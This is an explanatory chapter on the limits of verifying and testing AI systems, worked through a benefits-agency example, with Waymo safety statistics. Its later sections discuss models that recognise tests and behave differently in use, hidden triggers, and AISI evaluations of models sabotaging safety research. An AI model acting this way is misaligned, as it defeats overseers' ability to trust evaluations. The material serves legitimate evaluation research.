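A verifier could check the scoring module by tracking the range of possible values through each step of the calculation. On larger networks, the computed ranges quickly become too wide. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives an example with two inputs that each lie between −1 and 1. One neuron computes their sum and another their difference, so each output lies between −2 and 2. Adding the two outputs cancels the second input and leaves twice the first, which also lies between −2 and 2. But a verifier that tracks only the ranges adds them and gets −4 to 4. Over many layers, the ranges can grow so wide that they prove nothing, and the verifier has to return "unknown".

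Better methods track how the values depend on each other, and split the problem into cases when that is not enough. Each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative creates two cases, so n such ReLUs can create 2ⁿ cases. The collision-avoidance networks have 300 neurons, which could mean about 10⁹⁰ cases. The tools avoid checking nearly all of these individually by proving that whole groups are harmless.

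There is probably no fast method that can verify every ReLU network, because the problem is NP-complete. Such a method would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems for which researchers have found none in decades. One of the competition's benchmarks converts a logical formula into a network whose output can reach 1, under certain constraints, only if some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. Proving that the output stays below 1 is then the same task as proving that the formula has no solution.

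Memory is a more immediate limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin verified a network with one very wide layer whose parameters took up about 4 gigabytes, and the calculation needed nearly 27 gigabytes. Splitting the work between two processors halved the memory each one needed. This helps with larger networks but does not reduce the number of cases.

### What Rice's theorem implies

People sometimes cite Rice's theorem to argue that verifying AI is impossible in principle. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) summarises the theorem as saying that any non-trivial property of the behaviour of computer programs is undecidable. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. It is undecidable if no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether the program has it.

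*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) illustrates the reasoning with a program that carries out a calculation and opens a safe if the calculation ever finishes. The program is harmless only if the calculation runs forever. A tool that could always tell harmless programs from harmful ones could therefore tell whether any given calculation finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that. Another program in the paper opens the safe if it finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem in number theory. Certifying that program as harmless would require a proof of the conjecture.

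*Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) applies the theorem to the verification of "aligned" AI behaviour and concludes that the guarantees "can never be total". This is correct for a tool that has to judge every possible program, but verifying one particular network may still be possible. A feed-forward network, which passes data through a fixed series of layers, always stops after the same number of steps. Bollig shows that an algorithm can settle any question about such a network with ReLUs if the question uses only linear arithmetic. For recurrent networks, which can process inputs of unlimited length, some basic questions are undecidable.

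A language model with a limit on the length of its input and output is also a finite object, so in principle someone could check every input. In practice this would take too much computation, because a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs of 1,000 fragments.

Rice's theorem becomes relevant again when an AI system writes programs and runs them with no limit on time or memory. A time limit makes every rule checkable, but Pérez-Acle proves that, for some programs, an always-correct checker must do about as much work as running them for the whole limit. Such programs were not typical in simulations with 2.2 million random programs, but this is less reassuring if the system writing the programs is trying to get past the checker.

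Institutions can usually avoid the problem by rejecting some safe programs. The benefits agency could reject any program that contains an instruction to change payment records. Checking for the instruction is easy, though the agency would also reject a few harmless programs that never use it.

### Checking each output

Checking an answer is often much easier than proving that the system producing it is always right. The clearest case is mathematics, where an AI system can write a proof in a formal language and a small program can then check every step. Readers need to trust the checker and confirm that the formal statement means what they intended, but they can ignore how the AI system works.

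With verified code, a programmer or an AI system likewise supplies a program together with a proof that it meets its specification. Companies such as Intel and Amazon already use formal verification, according to Wing, though *From Scientific Texts to Verifiable Code* (2025) says that only a negligible fraction of code in use has such a proof. Writing the proofs has taken experts a great deal of time. If AI systems write them instead, people need only check the specification, but they must do so carefully because a program can be proved to meet the wrong specification.

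The power grid network in the table shows how much this can simplify the task. It is difficult to prove that the network's solutions are acceptable for every level of demand in a range. An operator could instead calculate whether each solution breaks the grid's constraints before using it, and fall back on a conventional method if it does. The fallback would need to be fast enough, but nobody would have to verify the network.

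Only part of the benefits agency's work suits this approach. The agency could require every flag to cite a rule and the figures that appear to break it. A short program could then confirm that the figures are in the claim file and that they do break the rule, and discard the flag if not. This would catch invented figures and bad arithmetic, but not a figure that the language model had misread from a payslip and copied into the file, because the program can check figures only against the file. A caseworker would have to check the payslip.

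A vendor can also prove which model produced an output, using cryptography that keeps the model's parameters secret. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes a system, zkGPT, that produces such a proof for GPT-2 in under 25 seconds, though it does not yet handle long answers. Proofs for much larger models would take far more computation. If that amount fell enough, an auditor could confirm that the agency was running the version evaluators had tested. This would be useful even though the proof does not show whether the answer is right.

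### Proving limits on the surrounding software

The other way to avoid the size limit is to prove something about the software that carries out the model's decisions. The proof can cover every possible output, so the model's size and complexity no longer matter. For example, if the model's account can only read the payment database, no output can change a record. The agency could verify the code that enforces this permission, which might be a few thousand lines long, and the proof would still hold when the vendor replaced the model.

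Hard limits work in a similar way. The agency could program its payment software to release a provisional payment whenever a flagged claim has waited ten days for a caseworker. Engineers could then prove that no flag delays a payment by more than ten days, however badly the model performs. This guarantee might help claimants more than a modest improvement in the model's accuracy, because long delays can do so much harm. The limit would also release some payments on false claims, and the agency would have to decide whether to accept that loss.

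These proofs still depend on an accurate description of the system. An administrator with a password may be able to change the record that the model cannot, and a fault in the operating system may let the model bypass the restriction. Limiting the model's actions also does little to limit its influence on people. The model could write a persuasive but false reason for refusing a claim, and a caseworker with the permissions it lacks could act on it.

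### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this kind of assurance to AI systems' effects on the world. Its three components correspond closely to Wing's formula. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, ideally after public deliberation. A verifier then produces auditable evidence that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a proof that covers every input or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

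They argue that testing alone cannot justify enough confidence in safety-critical systems, because testers may miss a serious failure. Users found ways around ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, although OpenAI had spent months evaluating the underlying model. They also compare AI with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and the failure rate fell below 0.4 per cent per decade once engineers had a better theory. The comparison supports the value of theory, but bridge engineers could measure their materials and loads. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants, who also demand strong evidence, have a similar advantage.

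For the benefits agency, the specification might be that wrongful flags cause serious hardship to no more than one eligible claimant in 100,000. The world model would have to predict what happens to a household when a payment is late, including whether relatives can lend it money and how long the landlord will wait for rent. It would also have to predict how caseworkers respond to the flags.

### The objection from the messy world

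Critics doubt that anyone can build such a model. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, points out that even physics, chemistry and biology lack anything like a complete set of symbolic rules. With such rules, a prover would still need accurate data about the starting conditions. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk, makes a similar case and gives the example of how little biologists know about much of our RNA. The speaker supports using AI to write verified software but does not think this can replace work on the safety of AI itself.

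The objection is stronger for social harms. Biologists may eventually discover what a piece of RNA does, but no discovery would settle disagreements about what counts as harm in a public debate. People also change their behaviour in response to the system. Landlords might become less patient once late payments were common, and a world model that was accurate at the start would then become wrong because of the system it was meant to make safe.

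Dalrymple and colleagues accept that terms such as "harm" are hard to formalise in general. They suggest defining them for each setting, or using several specifications at once so that safety does not depend on a single one. The world model could also be designed to make cautious predictions where knowledge is poor. Supporters of formal methods add that AI systems will make proofs and models much easier to produce, so the slow progress of the past may be a poor guide to future progress.

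Reducing the labour needed for proofs helps with software, where labour was the main problem, but it doesn't establish what a fair benefits decision is. Using several specifications reduces the danger of relying on one bad definition, though all of them may leave out the same harm. A world model can also be too cautious. If it assumes that any late payment might make someone homeless, no system could pass, and the present caseworkers would fail too.

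The most promising reply is to use a definition specific to the setting, because it can replace a vague harm with something the software controls. In some forms of collective decision-making, for instance, designers can prove that a procedure gives groups a defined level of representation. The benefits agency can likewise prove a limit on the length of a delay. But it can only estimate how many eligible people the system wrongly flags, using a sample of real claims, because that number depends on who applies and what their documents look like.

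## How much can testing show about how often a system fails?

Testing a sample of real claims lets the benefits agency estimate how often the system makes errors, and a larger sample makes the estimate more precise. A few thousand claims are usually enough to measure common errors. Measuring rare errors can take more claims than the agency receives in a year, and nobody could run enough trials to measure failures as rare as those that aircraft designers must prevent.

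### The rule of three

Suppose the agency in a larger state, with a million claims a year, wants to let the system refuse claims without a caseworker, but only if the system wrongly refuses fewer than 1 claim in 10,000. Its staff test the system on a random sample of last year's claims. Finding no wrongful refusals in 100 claims would prove much less than finding none in 100,000.

If the true rate of wrongful refusals is p, the chance that the system gets through n independent claims without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would produce a faultless test less than 5 per cent of the time. The upper limit on p is therefore the value at which

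(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, the agency needs about 30,000 faultless trials. Even then, a rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 100 wrongful refusals among a million claims.

Any failure during the test raises the number of trials, as the table shows.

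| Wrongful refusals in the test | 95% upper limit on the rate | Trials needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 105,000 |

A test that allows no failures also rejects many good systems. If a system's true failure rate is 1 in 20,000, half of what the agency permits, it has a 22 per cent chance of getting through 30,000 claims without a failure. The agency can make a wrongful rejection less likely by planning a larger test that tolerates a few failures, as long as it sets the number of failures allowed before seeing any results.

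The 95 per cent figure means that a system at or above the limit would rarely pass the test. It is not the probability that this system is below the limit, which also depends on what the agency had reason to believe before the test. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate what an observer with no prior knowledge should expect. After a faultless period of length t₀, the chance of a further faultless period of length t is t₀/(t₀ + t), so the observer should give only even odds that the system will run as long again without failing. After 30,000 claims without a failure, that means another 30,000, or about 11 days' work for the agency.

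The test need not be very expensive, because caseworkers looking for wrongful refusals need to check only the claims the system refuses. If it refuses 5 per cent of claims, they would review 1,500 files in a test on 30,000 claims. Finding out how many false claims the system pays would take a separate check of the approvals.

### Small groups need their own trials

The average failure rate across all claimants can be low even when the rate for a small group is much higher. Suppose seasonal workers make up 2 per cent of claimants. A random sample of 30,000 claims contains about 600 of theirs, so even a test that finds no wrongful refusals shows only that their rate is below 1 in 200. They make about 20,000 claims a year, and at that rate all 100 of the permitted wrongful refusals could fall on them.

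To show that the failure rate for seasonal workers is below 1 in 10,000 by random sampling, the agency would need about 1.5 million trials. It could instead test 30,000 seasonal workers' claims directly, but it takes a year and a half to receive that many. For a group that makes up 0.1 per cent of claimants, it would take 30 years. For groups this small, the agency has to accept a weaker limit on the failure rate or have a caseworker decide their claims.

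### Failures too rare to test for

The same arithmetic gives discouraging results for rare disasters. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement that civil airliners have less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation, though at the time that figure excluded software faults. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10 per cent chance of one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems, so the requirement is less extreme than it sounds.

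By the rule of three, showing that a system fails less than once per billion hours would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its first failure would come after 10 billion hours on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure, which would give only a rough estimate of the rate.

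Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but answer quickly. If a system gets ten inputs a second in use and each takes a tenth of a second to test, the expected test lasts 1.14 million years. With one input a day, it lasts 1.32 years. Many AI systems in offices fit this exception, and an agency with enough computers could run a year's claims through a model in a short time. But as they point out, someone also has to determine whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it.

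Evidence from outside the test can help a little. If a vendor's last n systems all met the requirement, Littlewood and Strigini put the next one's chance of meeting it at (n + 1)/(n + 2), assuming that the projects are alike and that the observer started with no opinion. Eight successes out of eight therefore give 90 per cent, far below the confidence an airliner needs. They also show that 1,000 hours of testing can justify even odds of a million hours without failure only for someone who practically believed beforehand that the system would last that long. Regulators still approve aircraft, using evidence about the design and how engineers produced it.

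### What Waymo's miles show

Driverless cars are the best case for measuring the rate of a rare failure by counting, because companies have run so many of them. Human drivers in the United States were causing 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles when RAND, an American policy research organisation, published *Driving to Safety* in 2016. In it, Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

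Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is almost the 275 million miles required by RAND's test, but Waymo's record does not meet the test, which also requires that nobody die. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, a review of 78 of the company's more serious crashes between August 2025 and March 2026, includes one in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, landed in the path of another car and died. After one death, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

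The test also doesn't account for fault, and in 48 of the 78 crashes another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. But excluding crashes that were someone else's fault would make the comparison unfair unless researchers did the same for human drivers.

Even a perfect record over 275 million miles would show only that the cars were no worse than average. Kalra and Paddock calculate that if the cars were 20 per cent safer than human drivers, they would need to drive more than 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of demonstrating it. A larger improvement would take fewer miles to demonstrate. The national death rate is also a poor benchmark for taxis that mostly drive on city streets, because it includes rural roads and motorways. Waymo acknowledges that it hasn't driven far enough to test for a difference in deaths.

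The record provides much stronger evidence about injuries, which are more common. Waymo's comparison implies that human drivers in the same areas would have had about 58 crashes involving a serious injury or death over that distance, while its cars had about 3. For crashes with any injury, the figures are about 1,020 for human drivers and 180 for Waymo. Differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance.

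Independent researchers reached a similar conclusion from less data. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by IIHS, which American insurers fund, covers about 50 million miles up to the end of 2024. It found 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind that people normally report to the police, and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. The reduction in reportable crashes was 76 per cent in Phoenix but 35 per cent in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4 per cent higher than the human rate.

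These results apply to the conditions in which the cars drove. The human figures exclude freeways, and none of the cities has much snow. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The results also depend on which crashes Waymo counts. Its comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car. The company has a fair reason, since police records treat human drivers the same way, but the rule excludes some of the harm a badly stopped car can do. In October 2025, for example, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway it was not qualified to use, and it stopped in a traffic lane. An SUV swerving around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below.

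Waymo also collected these miles by operating the service, so officials deciding in 2020 whether to let it carry the public in Phoenix could not have had them. Other companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rates yet.

### Do the test cases resemble the real ones?

The rule of three applies only if the test cases are a fair sample of the cases the system will meet. Suppose the system wrongly refuses 1 in 20,000 claims from people with one employer and 1 in 500 from seasonal workers with five. If seasonal workers make up 1 per cent of the vendor's test cases, the overall rate is 0.7 in 10,000 and the system meets the requirement. In a farming state where they make up 20 per cent of claimants, the same system wrongly refuses 4.4 in 10,000. A larger test with the vendor's mix of cases would still give a rate of about 0.7 in 10,000.

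Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that testing a program in one setting could not predict its reliability in another. The College of Policing's *The validation and verification of artificial intelligence (AI) tools*, guidance for British police forces, likewise tells each force to test machine-learning tools on its own data, however much testing others have done. The benefits agency can start by testing on last year's claims, but next year's may differ if a large factory closes or fraudsters learn what the system accepts. A model that can tell when evaluators are testing it creates a different problem, which no number of trials would solve.

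### Is there a correct answer to score against?

The agency can count a trial as faultless only if somebody knows the right answer. The easiest answers to obtain are the caseworkers' decisions from last year, but if they were wrong on 1 claim in 100, a sample of 30,000 contains 300 wrong answers. A perfect system would then seem to fail 300 times, while a system that had learned the caseworkers' mistakes could seem to make none. The agency is trying to detect a failure rate 100 times lower than the error rate of the answers it is checking against. It would need experienced staff to decide each disputed refusal again, preferably without seeing the earlier decision, and even they may disagree where the law is vague.

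Accuracy can also be misleading when the event a system looks for is rare. Suppose that 10 claims in 10,000 are fraudulent. A system that approves every claim is right 99.9 per cent of the time but catches no fraud. A system that catches all ten frauds but also refuses ten eligible people is equally accurate. The College of Policing therefore tells forces not to use accuracy for rare events. It recommends precision, the share of the system's alarms that are correct, and recall, the share of real cases that it finds. The second system has a recall of 100 per cent but a precision of 50 per cent, because half the people it refuses are eligible.

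Vendors often offer benchmark scores instead of results on an agency's own cases. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, which developers use to compare models. It is valid if its score measures the ability people think it measures. A benchmark for "document understanding" may use clean, typed pages and short questions, in which case a high score is little evidence of how well the system reads photographed payslips.

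Human graders don't necessarily solve this. *The Open-Box Fallacy* cites Wen and colleagues (2024), who found that training models on human ratings can make their wrong answers more convincing to evaluators. Scores can then rise without any improvement in the answers. The effect appeared on complex question-answering and programming tasks, where mistakes are hard to spot. The College of Policing suggests asking experts whether they prefer a witness statement written by an AI tool or one written by an officer, and this test could have the same weakness. An expert who has not read the interview transcript may prefer the more fluent statement, even if it contains something the witness never said.

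### Uneven ability across similar tasks

Even a valid score on one task may not predict how well a system does on another. In Dell'Acqua and colleagues' field experiment with consultants, AI helped with many tasks but did harm on one. People could not easily have guessed which one, because the tasks a model finds hard are often not the ones people find hard. A model may handle a complicated claim and still fail on a simple one, which would be rare for a caseworker.

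This means that testing requires more trials. If the agency handles ten types of claim in equal numbers, a test on 30,000 claims includes only 3,000 of each type. If the system makes no errors, the test shows only that the failure rate for each type is below 1 in 1,000. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 for every type would take 300,000 trials without an error. The agency also has to decide how finely to divide the claims, and it may not think of the distinction that matters, such as whether a payslip gives dates in words or figures.

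The experiment also measured people working with AI rather than AI alone. If caseworkers will see the system's recommendation before they decide, the agency should test the caseworkers and the system together. A model that is right more often than the caseworkers could still make their decisions worse if they accept its mistakes and overrule its correct answers.

### Errors that come together

The rule of three holds only if each trial gives new information. Suppose the agency's 30,000 test claims come from 300 employers, with 100 claims from each, and that the system either reads an employer's payslips correctly or misreads them all. The test then contains only 300 independent trials. A faultless result shows that the system misreads fewer than 1 in 100 payslip layouts, and the limit on wrongful refusals is 100 times weaker than it looks. Artificial test claims can have the same problem.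 A million claims generated from 50 templates may reveal little more than the 50 templates would.

Mileage records have this weakness too, because every car in a fleet may run the same software. In April 2026 the Chinese service Apollo Go appeared to shut down suddenly in Wuhan, and its taxis stopped across the city, some on freeways. Understanding AI reports that several crashes seem to have followed. The number of crashes per mile would have given little warning of a failure that stops every car at once.

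One popular remedy is to run two different models and refuse a claim only if both would refuse it. But Littlewood and Strigini explain that even separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. If each model wrongly refuses 1 eligible claim in 100 and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 1 in 10,000. Suppose instead that 2 per cent of eligible claims are hard, and each model wrongly refuses a random half of those and none of the rest. Each model is still wrong on 1 claim in 100, but both are wrong on 1 in 200, which is 50 times as often as with independent errors. The second model is still worth having, but the agency must measure the benefit on real claims.

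### What an update does to earlier evidence

All these calculations also assume that the system stays the same. Vendors change their models often, and a change that corrects one error can introduce another. Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much a bad fix can reduce reliability. Engineers have to run the corrected version for a long time before they can be confident that it is even as reliable as the program was before its last failure. The problem is probably worse for a language model than for ordinary software, because retraining the model to correct one error can change its behaviour on unrelated cases.

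Repairs also bring diminishing returns. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, engineers fixed faults as failures revealed them. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures appear first, which leaves the ones that rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

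Frequent updates can make it impossible to establish a strict limit on a system's failure rate from use alone. An agency that handles 100,000 claims a year and gets a new version every month sees about 8,300 claims per version. If none goes wrong, it can show that the version's failure rate is below about 1 in 2,800. Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases because dividing them would leave too few for each. The pooled figure is a fair measure of the service's effect so far, but it cannot show that the newest release is as safe as the average.

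The College of Policing advises forces to lock a tool before any real-world trial, so that it can't change during the test. The benefits agency can keep its 30,000 test claims and run each later version on them. Caseworkers then need to check only the claims that the old and new versions decide differently. There may be a few dozen of these, few enough to check for every update.

The vendor must not see those claims, because it could adjust the system until it passed. Repeated attempts weaken the test even if the vendor never sees them. If a vendor submits 20 versions that each have only a 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. The agency should therefore add fresh claims for each new version and record every attempt.

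## What can tests of behaviour not establish?

A test on a random sample of the agency's own claims shows how often the system makes errors on claims like those. It shows less about what the system will do after the test, because two systems that give the same answers to every test case can give different answers later. This matters mainly because many language models can distinguish a test from real work at least some of the time.

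### Two systems with identical results

Suppose the agency tests two systems, A and B, on 30,000 of last year's claims, and both decide every claim correctly. System A always follows the same rules. System B follows those rules until the agency starts using it on 1 March, and then refuses every tenth claim. The agency could not tell the two systems apart by testing them on last year's claims, however many it used.

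The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this problem in the 1950s by inventing the word "grue", which applies to green things examined before a certain date and to blue things not examined before then. If the date is still in the future, every emerald examined so far fits "all emeralds are grue" as well as it fits "all emeralds are green".

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, makes a similar argument about AI in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*. He compares two rules a language model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. All the evidence from before that moment fits both rules. The date has passed, but the argument works as well with a later one.

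Arvan adds that a model can face a practically infinite range of situations, while researchers can observe only a few of them. They can't observe some of the most important ones, because nobody can safely give a model real power over society to see what it does. He concludes that safety tests can at best create an illusion of safety, and that studying a model's internal workings has the same weakness. He would instead rely on the methods societies use with people, such as policing and social incentives.

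One objection is that this reasoning would also rule out trusting people and bridges. Fifty years of standing doesn't exclude the possibility that a bridge will collapse next week, and a perfect record doesn't exclude the possibility that a surgeon will become careless in January. Nobody closes the bridge or dismisses the surgeon on these grounds. The same reasoning would also count against Arvan's remedy, because all the evidence that policing deters crime comes from the past.

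The reply refutes the claim that tests show nothing. But people have reasons to trust bridges besides the bridges' record, so the reply doesn't show that a model deserves as much trust as a bridge.

### The assumptions behind ordinary trust

An engineer who predicts that a bridge will hold assumes that the steel will keep its properties and that future loads will resemble past ones. Physics also gives the engineer good reason to believe that the steel won't fail just because a certain date arrives. The assumption that the bridge is no stronger during an inspection than at other times is so safe for bridges that nobody states it.

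A language model meets some of these assumptions quite well. If the agency locks the version, the model's parameters stay fixed, which makes it more stable in that respect than a caseworker, who can get tired or resentful. The agency can make the test cases resemble real ones by sampling its own claims.

Background knowledge is a weaker guide to language models than to people. People have thousands of years of experience with one another, and know that few can keep up a pretence for decades. Nobody has comparable experience with language models, or a theory that predicts their behaviour as physics predicts that of steel. It is still reasonable to consider Arvan's date rule very unlikely, because nothing in ordinary training would reward a model for following it. But a rule such as "be careful when the work looks like a test" is more plausible, because developers train models partly on tasks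 that they grade, and a model could learn habits that apply only where grading seems likely.

Santos-Grueiro (2026) points out in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that standard statistical inference assumes the process producing the data does not depend on the procedure for studying it. Volkswagen violated this assumption with diesel cars whose software detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Regulators could have repeated the same test a thousand times without learning what the cars emitted on the road.

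### When good behaviour cannot reveal a system's aims

Santos-Grueiro's main theorem, published in February 2026, gives conditions under which this problem has no solution. Each hypothesis in the theorem is about a system's underlying aims and implies how the system would behave in every possible exchange. A test identifies the right hypothesis if no other hypothesis implies the same results.

The theorem assumes that evaluators see only a finite set of exchanges, and that the system's behaviour can depend on a signal that differs between testing and use. It also assumes that at least two hypotheses predict the same behaviour in every exchange the test could include, but different behaviour elsewhere. These hypotheses give every possible set of test results the same probability, so no method of scoring the results can be used to determine which is true, and adding more cases from the same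 test will not help.

The proof is short because its last assumption, that such a pair of hypotheses exists, is already close to the conclusion. The assumption is hard to deny for a large language model, but the theorem does not establish how likely a particular model is to have the bad aims. Santos-Grueiro describes the theorem as a conditional result, not a universal impossibility.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent must cross a grid containing deadly lava. All 1,000 test layouts have guardrails around the bridge, but half the layouts in use do not. One possible agent avoids lava everywhere. A second depends on the guardrails to find its way and fails without them. A third takes a risky short cut whenever there are few guardrails, to save steps. All three pass the test. Training on more varied layouts might fix the second agent, which is merely fragile. The third has a different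 aim, and the same training might only teach it to recognise tests by some other sign.

Santos-Grueiro also derives a more encouraging result. A system can behave differently in tests only to the extent that something reveals the difference:

V ≤ √(2I)

V is the most that the probability of any action can differ between testing and use. I measures how much the system's inputs reveal about whether it is in a test. If testing and use are equally likely, I ranges from 0, when the inputs reveal nothing, to about 0.69, when they always reveal which it is. If I is 0.005, V is at most 10 percentage points. Guaranteeing a V below 1 in 1,000 would require an I below 0.0000005, which nobody could confirm in practice.

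Even so, the formula suggests that the agency should run the system on new claims as they come in, while caseworkers make the actual decisions. Last year's claims could reveal the test, because they have last year's dates on them and may arrive in one large batch. If the inputs are exactly those the system would receive in use, it has no evidence that it is being tested.

### How wrong an estimate of risk can be

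*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) calculates how far an estimate of risk can be from the truth. It considers a system that behaves like a safe one except when its input has a particular feature, called the trigger. The trigger can be something ordinary, such as snow on the road for a self-driving car that engineers tested mostly in dry weather.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
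|---|---|---|
| m | Number of test cases, which the evaluator draws at random | 10,000 |
| ε | Largest share of test cases that contain the trigger | 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000 |
| δ | Smallest share of cases in use that contain the trigger | 0.2, or 1 in 5 |
| L | How much worse the average outcome is when the trigger is present, from 0 to 1 | 1 |

The evaluator has to estimate the average harm per case in use. Srivastava proves that, for at least one of the two systems (the safe one or the one with the trigger), the expected error of any estimate is at least

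(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

The chance that all m test cases miss the trigger is at least (1 − ε)ᵐ. If they do, both systems give the same answers, although their risks in use differ by at least δL. An evaluator can then do no better than chance at telling them apart, and an estimate on the wrong side of the midpoint between the two risks is off by at least δL/2. Multiplying this error by the one-half chance of being on the wrong side gives the division by four.

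In the example, δL/4 is 0.05 and (1 − ε)ᵐ is about 0.905, so the error is at least about 0.045. If the systems make no other mistakes, the first has a true risk of zero and the second fails on a fifth of all cases. The second system would still pass all 10,000 tests about nine times in ten. By the rule of three, the evaluator needs about 3/0.00001, or 300,000, cases to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one trigger.

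If the trigger is rare in the vendor's test cases but common in a farming state, as seasonal work might be, the agency can solve the problem by testing on its own claims. This raises ε to 0.2, so 14 random claims are enough for a 95 per cent chance of including a seasonal worker. The result is discouraging only when the trigger is much rarer in tests than in use and the evaluator cannot correct the difference. The hardest trigger to deal with would be the absence of any sign of a test.

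Both formal results describe the worst case. Srivastava assumes that the unsafe system is indistinguishable from a safe one on every input without the trigger, and says the bounds do not imply that typical models have such triggers. Ordinary faults are usually easier to find. For example, a system that misreads payslips from people with five employers will probably misread some from people with three.

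Evaluators can also choose their cases deliberately. Someone who suspects a problem with payslips can write a hundred strange ones and follow up on any odd answers. Srivastava's bound for this kind of testing is much weaker, at (εL/4)(1 − mε). With the same numbers, the guaranteed error is only about 0.000002, roughly 20,000 times smaller than before. To cover every possible strategy, the proof places the trigger at random among all inputs, so the trigger rarely comes up in use and does fairly little harm on average. The theorem leaves open whether well-chosen questions would find the trigger.

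Santos-Grueiro uses a small trained model and Srivastava uses cryptography to show that someone could deliberately build a system that behaves well in tests and differently elsewhere. Neither shows that ordinary training produces such a system.

### Can real models recognise a test?

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier benchmark of evaluation awareness by Needham and colleagues (2025), who asked nine leading models whether each of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources came from a test or from real use. The score, AUROC, is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random transcript of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts in which a model worked as an agent, carrying out a task with software tools.

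Li and colleagues built a benchmark with 746 transcripts and tested 12 models, which scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model scored highest. The top scorer, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, is no longer a recent model, so the best current models can probably score higher.

These scores are less precise than they look. Li and colleagues found that all the models they compared tended to rate transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use, so writing style affected the results. The wording of the questions also affected them, and a set of questions that worked well for one model could understate another's ability by up to 0.08. The transcripts of real use came from public sources and may not resemble any company's actual traffic. Nobody has checked whether the models answered honestly.

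Recognising a test when someone asks is also different from noticing it unprompted, and neither proves that the model will act differently. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) notes that some studies measure how a model internally represents a test, while others measure what it writes or does. Counting how often models mention a test is easy but can miss much of their awareness. Li and colleagues cite research in which models that do not write out their reasoning mention tests less than 1 per cent of the time, but do not obviously behave as though they were unaware of them.

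*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises some evidence that awareness of being tested affects models' behaviour. Abdelnabi and Salem changed models' internal signals of test awareness and found that safety-related behaviour changed too, though the size and direction of the effect varied between models. Schoen and colleagues added or removed remarks about evaluation in a model's written reasoning, which changed how often the model took covert actions. Another study suggests that knowledge about evaluations may make a model behave more safely even if it never mentions evaluations.

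### Looking for sabotage in four models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has tried to make its tests hard for models to recognise as tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) reports on whether Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5 would sabotage AI safety research.

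Each model worked as a research assistant inside a simulated AI company, while another model played the human users and produced any tool results. The researchers varied the purpose of the research, the task, whether the assistant worked alone, and whether the research would change the assistant itself or a different model. An AI grader then looked for sabotage, and people reviewed a sample of the cases it flagged.

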